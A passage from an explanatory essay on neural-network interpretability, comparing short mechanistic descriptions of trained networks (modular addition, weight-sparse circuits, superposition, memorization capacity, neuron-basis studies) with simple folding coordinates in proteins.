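One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985. Adding a second frequency, k = 40, lowers the neighbours' total to 0.39 out of 2. The closest wrong answers are then off by 3 and score 1.91, so the margin grows from 0.0015 to 0.09. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers in the 2023 study used between three and eight frequencies. There are 56 to choose from, so listing five of them takes about 30 bits. A complete description also needs the formula and the strength of each frequency.

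These few frequencies summarise the computation somewhat as Q summarises folding. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by removing particular frequencies from the network and checking the effect, so it describes the mechanism as well as the function. They also used it to track grokking during training. After memorising the examples, the network gradually develops the rotation method while its answers to new problems are still poor, and then loses what it memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised answers, which mask the general method until they are removed. Weight decay would remove them once the rotation method works well enough to make them unnecessary.

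However, training does not always produce the same short mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* cites work in which simpler networks without attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, used every available frequency. Changing the training settings also changed the method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies in two-layer networks to a lottery won by components that happen to start with an advantage.

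Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case, because the numbers form a circle and sines and cosines naturally describe anything with that symmetry. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found other modular calculations harder to analyse, partly because some have no known exact algorithm of this kind. The example proves that ordinary training can produce a short mechanism, but it gives little idea of how often this happens when the task has no short rule.

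### Training with few connections

Researchers can also impose simplicity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

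The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how compact their mechanisms were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections among them) that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit ruined the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

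The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because more text dilutes the average. It did fail, even with the rest of the network switched back on. Predicting such a failure is a demanding test of a short mechanism, much as predicting the folding rate is a more demanding test of Q than separating folded from unfolded chains.

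The limit on weights is an added pressure, and the resulting sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, though larger models improved this trade-off. Gao and colleagues doubt that the method will ever produce models as capable as the best dense ones. Even with the limit, the circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out further components with another 1,217 connections.

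Dense models are trained without this sparsity limit, and their smallest circuits for the same tasks are 16 times as large. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly found that many single weights have a clear explanation in sparse models but not in a dense Pythia model. Protein designers who selected only for low native energy also got fast folding, but training a language model only for low loss does not seem to yield small circuits in the same way.

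However, this conclusion depends on counting individual units and connections. A dense model might use an equally simple method but spread each step over many units. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which is some evidence for this. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to switch to the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

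## Why trained networks may resist short descriptions

A dense language model may spread each step over many units because it has too few units to give every step its own. It has to track many properties of a text, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a river. Researchers call these properties features and usually picture each one as a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the network adds to its activations when the property is present. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the features interfere with one another.

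### Superposition as frustration

Two features do not interfere if their directions are perpendicular. In a plane, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so among three features at least one pair must overlap. The best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, which gives every pair an overlap of ½ (the size of the cosine of the angle between them). Setting two of them at a right angle removes their overlap but raises the third one's overlap with each to 0.71, just as satisfying one pair of spins on a triangle makes the other pairs worse.

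For d features in h dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square) cannot be smaller than

√[(d − h) / (h·(d − 1))].

With 3,072 features in 1,024 dimensions, the overlap between feature directions is at best 0.026. This is only slightly better than the typical overlap between random directions, which is 1/√h, or 0.031, where h is the number of dimensions. Overlaps this small do little harm if few features are present at once. When two are present, an absent feature receives a stray signal of about 0.044, compared with 1 for a feature that is present.

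In January 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob reported an experiment that shows what this conflict does to a network's weights. The input is a long list of numbers. Two or three are 1, the rest are 0, and all have a little random noise added. The network passes the list through a single intermediate layer and has to output it without the noise. Vaintrob trained two such networks, with the same number of weights, on practically unlimited data. One had more intermediate units than its list had entries. The other had only 1,024 units for a list of 3,072 entries, so it had to use superposition.

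With enough units, each unit handles at most one entry in the best solution, and the weights took about five values. With too few units, the weights still formed clusters but looked random within each one.

The irregularity comes from entries sharing units. With three entries for every unit, some sharing is unavoidable, and when two entries share a unit, the presence of one disturbs the output for the other. Moving an entry to a different unit ends one conflict but starts another with the entries already there. Suppose, for illustration, that each entry uses 32 of the 1,024 units. Two entries then share one unit on average, but a little over a third of pairs share none, about as many share one, and the rest share two or more. Fisher's inequality, a theorem of combinatorics, shows that at most 1,024 entries could overlap so that every pair shares the same number of units. Very many patterns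 of connections are about equally good, as in a spin glass, and training ends in one of them. Each weight then shifts slightly to compensate for the overlaps around it, which vary across the network.

The task, rounding every number to 0 or 1, takes one line to state. But at 32 units per entry, recording which connections the network uses would take about 600,000 bits. In this experiment, training corresponds to folding and the loss to energy, so the frustration is among the weights. That frustration still matters after training because the finished network processes every input with these irregular weights.

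Vaintrob considers such noise partly good news for anyone trying to understand networks. In physical systems, small-scale disorder often makes large-scale behaviour less dependent on the details. In the random energy model, for example, the formulas describe the landscape's roughness with one number, ΔE, and don't include the energies of individual conformations. If the irregularities in a network's weights have equally predictable statistics, we could describe them by their typical size without listing their individual values. We could then predict how often the network makes mistakes, though not on which inputs.

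This remains a hope. Vaintrob's theory predicts a bell curve within each cluster, but the outer clusters had additional structure. The write-up is preliminary, and the units used an unusual function that simplifies the theory. With more standard choices, the weights still formed clusters, but the theory described them less well.

Language models have a similar problem in the connections between their layers. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of activations, the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even if researchers knew every feature exactly, the residual stream would still have too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Two features can therefore appear strongly connected even though they never occur together. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference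 weights when they are useless or harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens (words and word fragments). If researchers could reliably identify the interference, they could delete it from the description, which might then be much shorter.

### One fold against many tasks

Superposition matters more because a language model has more to represent than a small protein, which evolution has selected for one native state. The model has to continue text on almost any subject, and many of the facts it needs, such as the capitals of France and Peru, cannot be derived from one another. A complete description of the model must include every such fact it can recall, so the amount it stores sets a lower limit on the description's length.

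Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model can compress the sequences, because a token it predicts with probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to record. If it gives every correct token a probability of one half, a sequence takes 64 bits, and the model must already hold the other 640. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of bits a model held rose, then levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to its number of weights.

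| Setting | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|
| Hopfield memory of 1,000 units at its limit | 0.28 |
| Small transformers trained on random labels | 0.78 |
| Earlier estimate for language models | About 2 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports the figure of 0.78, using a similar method in a different setting. Storage per weight evidently depends on the network, the data and the training. All the measured values are lower limits on what a network could hold, since training may not use the weights as efficiently as possible. Doubling the precision of the weights increased storage by less than a tenth, so most of the extra bits held no data.

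For a model with 8 billion weights, the numbers in the table can be read as gigabytes. If the model were full of random sequences at 3.6 bits per weight, no complete description of it could be shorter than 3.6 gigabytes, over a fifth of the 16 gigabytes its weights occupy at 16 bits each. The limit is lower for a model trained on ordinary text, because some of its capacity goes to general patterns that may have short descriptions. But even if only a tenth of the capacity held irreducible facts, they would fill 360 megabytes.

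Limited capacity also pushes a model toward general patterns. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store only 0.002 bits per token. In their experiments on web text, models began to improve on new text only once the training data exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to use the same information for several. With enough training text, the models could complete passages from the training data no more often than passages they hadn't seen. But a fact that appears in thousands of documents counts as a general pattern in these measurements, and it still needs its own entry in a complete description.

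A defender of short descriptions can reply that even if a network stores a long table of facts, there may be a short description of how it uses them. Proteins support this reply. Q, the fraction of native contacts formed, replaces an astronomical number of conformations with a curve, and the same diffusion equation applies to every protein that has a good folding coordinate. Q does not shorten the sequence, though, because listing 200 native contacts in a chain of 100 residues takes about 2,500 bits, while the sequence takes only about 430. A Hopfield memory likewise has a long list of patterns and a one-line rule for recall.

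The reply works only if the procedure can be separated from the table. The two cannot be separated in an overloaded Hopfield memory, because the patterns interfere until recall fails. A language model also does more than recall facts, and grammar, arithmetic and programming may each need their own procedure.

### The same image from different networks

A network can reach a low loss on a task full of regularities without using them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image of its entire function. Plotting one unit's activation at every pixel produces an image of what that unit computes.

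The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose parents from 15 images at a time, and the site randomly altered the networks that drew those parents to produce the next generation. The networks started small and occasionally gained units or connections. One lineage led to a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layout and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull. The two networks' images look identical.

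In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the two sides do not match until the output layer, and many units show fine detail that looks little like a skull. Changing one weight in the evolved network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while doing so in the trained network distorted the image without any clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because jobs that should be independent affect each other.

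Both networks compute the same function, but the evolved one has a much shorter mechanism. To check whether the trained network is equally orderly but spreads its order across combinations of units, Kumar and colleagues looked for such combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still appeared disordered, while the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways. Networks with standard units gave similar results.

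The Picbreeder skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the final image. The evolutionary method alone does not explain the difference between the two networks. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same method, given fixed Picbreeder images as targets and no people choosing along the way, produced networks with significantly more units and connections than the originals.

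People on Picbreeder chose among randomly altered networks, so lineages that still drew coherent pictures after an alteration probably had an advantage. This resembles Sakata and colleagues' model of evolving spins, in which noise favored unfrustrated interactions. The trained skull network, by contrast, only had to match the pixels.

These cases are hard to generalise from. Kumar and colleagues examined three images in detail, all of them successes from a site where most possible images are shapeless blobs. Each trained network also saw only one picture. A language model meets the same regularity in countless texts, which may make it more efficient to represent that regularity once. They suggest testing this by training one network on many skulls, but they did not run the experiment. Gradient descent can sometimes find a tidy method, as it does for modular addition.

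Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Inconsistent answers suggest that a model uses different methods for the same task, but correct answers do not show that it uses only one.

Kumar and colleagues also describe studies of a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board with many local rules, each for a particular combination of squares, instead of one general rule for capturing pieces. This is better evidence of fracture because it comes from the network's internal workings, but the model was trained on only one game.

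Some researchers think of training as selection among circuits, which would make it more like evolution. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that this view leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as one circuit. A protein sequence has clear boundaries, but it is not obvious where one circuit ends and another begins in something like the trained skull network.

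### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Researchers cannot inspect every neuron's behaviour on every input to a large language model, so they disagree about which parts to study. In 2023 Anthropic researchers argued that the most obvious candidates, the individual neurons in a transformer's layers, are not natural units for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

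Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model performs when an autoencoder's approximation replaces the activations at one point in the model. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several such replacements. The estimate relies on extrapolation and predates newer methods, but it shows that a readable list of features can leave out much of what a model has learned.

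Later work has renewed support for using neurons as the units of description. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as autoencoder features do, without requiring a second network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They suggest that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

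Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains the early examples of mixed neurons. In InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds.

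This may explain the contrast with Vaintrob's experiment. The entries in Vaintrob's lists were unrelated, so there was no natural pair to merge. Real features are often related, and a network short of units can merge similar ones and lose only some detail.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position. Linsefors expects a transformer to use something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in its neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, the neurons could be readable even though the connections between them contain much of the interference that Turner and colleagues describe.

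In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons have only one use. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both when the text concerns the Gospel writer and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its output is simple to describe, although the topics that activate it are unrelated.

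Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. The table of facts is therefore partly readable, but each entry is spread over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to several entries.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its strong activations with ones a language model simulated from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair, leaving more than a quarter, even though the test covered only the activations that are easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons really have several unrelated roles.

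Any such result, including a claim that a neuron has one job, needs to be compared with a random control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The frustration index for proteins already includes a random control, because it compares every native contact with random replacements.

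### Readable parts and a short whole

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has a function that can be described in a sentence, a complete description of a large model could still be very long, because the model has so many neurons and uses so many of them at once.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured this in 23 open models. For every token, the test keeps the most active neurons, sets the rest to zero, and finds how many the model needs for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues had found such a rise after removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the specialised parts of their model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for a single token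 rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. It also rose with size in the three other families of dense models tested, though in one of them by a factor of only 1.4.

The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, has about 1.3 million neurons. Describing each neuron in 20 words, at roughly 10 bits per word, would take about 270 million bits. The weights take 430 billion bits at 16 bits each, about 1,600 times as many, so by this measure the model would be highly compressible.

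But the descriptions would probably be too short to be complete. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store up to 97 billion bits. If irreducible facts filled 1 per cent of this capacity, they would take up more than three times as much space as all the descriptions together. The descriptions also leave out how strongly the neurons affect one another, which determines what the model does when thousands of neurons are active at once.

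Proteins show that a process can have readable parts without being simple. The residues in a frustrated chain are as easy to identify as those in a chain that folds well, and they interact by the same rules. The chain that folds well is simpler because its interactions support the same structure, so the differences among its conformations average out. The neuron studies show that many parts of a language model have clear meanings, but not yet that the combined effect of those parts depends on only a few numbers.

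### A test with a few numbers fixed in advance

Researchers defined Q from a protein's native structure, then checked whether it predicted folding times and located transition states. In a comparable test for a language model, researchers would choose a few internal quantities in advance and use them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Some small or simplified networks have passed versions of this test. For example, the soft mode of a resistor network shows where damage will impair the network most, and the bracket circuit predicted errors on long lists.

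The closest attempt in ordinary language models uses single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the activations changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so the neurons influence behaviour as well as reflecting it. But each set of neurons covers one narrow topic, and recognising harmful text is easier than predicting how a model will respond to it.

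Anthropic's J-lens covers a wider range of behaviour. Elie's *J-space, open models* explains that it makes a small change at one layer, records how the final layer responds, and averages the result over many prompts. The average links directions in the earlier layer to words in the output. Hugging Face's *J-Space* calls for evidence that such a representation has a causal role and that the model uses it in different contexts. The directions are fixed in advance, as the test requires, but there are thousands of them. The method also may not suit every model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it did worse than a simpler method at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

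Other researchers have rewritten the computation behind a single output as one linear map per input token, and found that these maps use very few dimensions. But the maps have to be recalculated for every input, which is like having to find a new folding coordinate for every run of the same protein.

None of these attempts predicts a language model's behaviour across ordinary inputs from a few quantities chosen beforehand. A convincing test would also need unfamiliar inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests nonsense text, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

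Such a test could start with one kind of decision, for example whether a model refuses a request. Researchers would use one set of prompts to choose perhaps ten internal quantities and fix a formula that turns them into a probability of refusal. They would then apply the formula to a different kind of prompt and compare its accuracy with the accuracy they get from ten random directions and from a classifier that uses only the prompt. Finally, they would change the chosen quantities directly and check whether refusals changed as the formula predicts.
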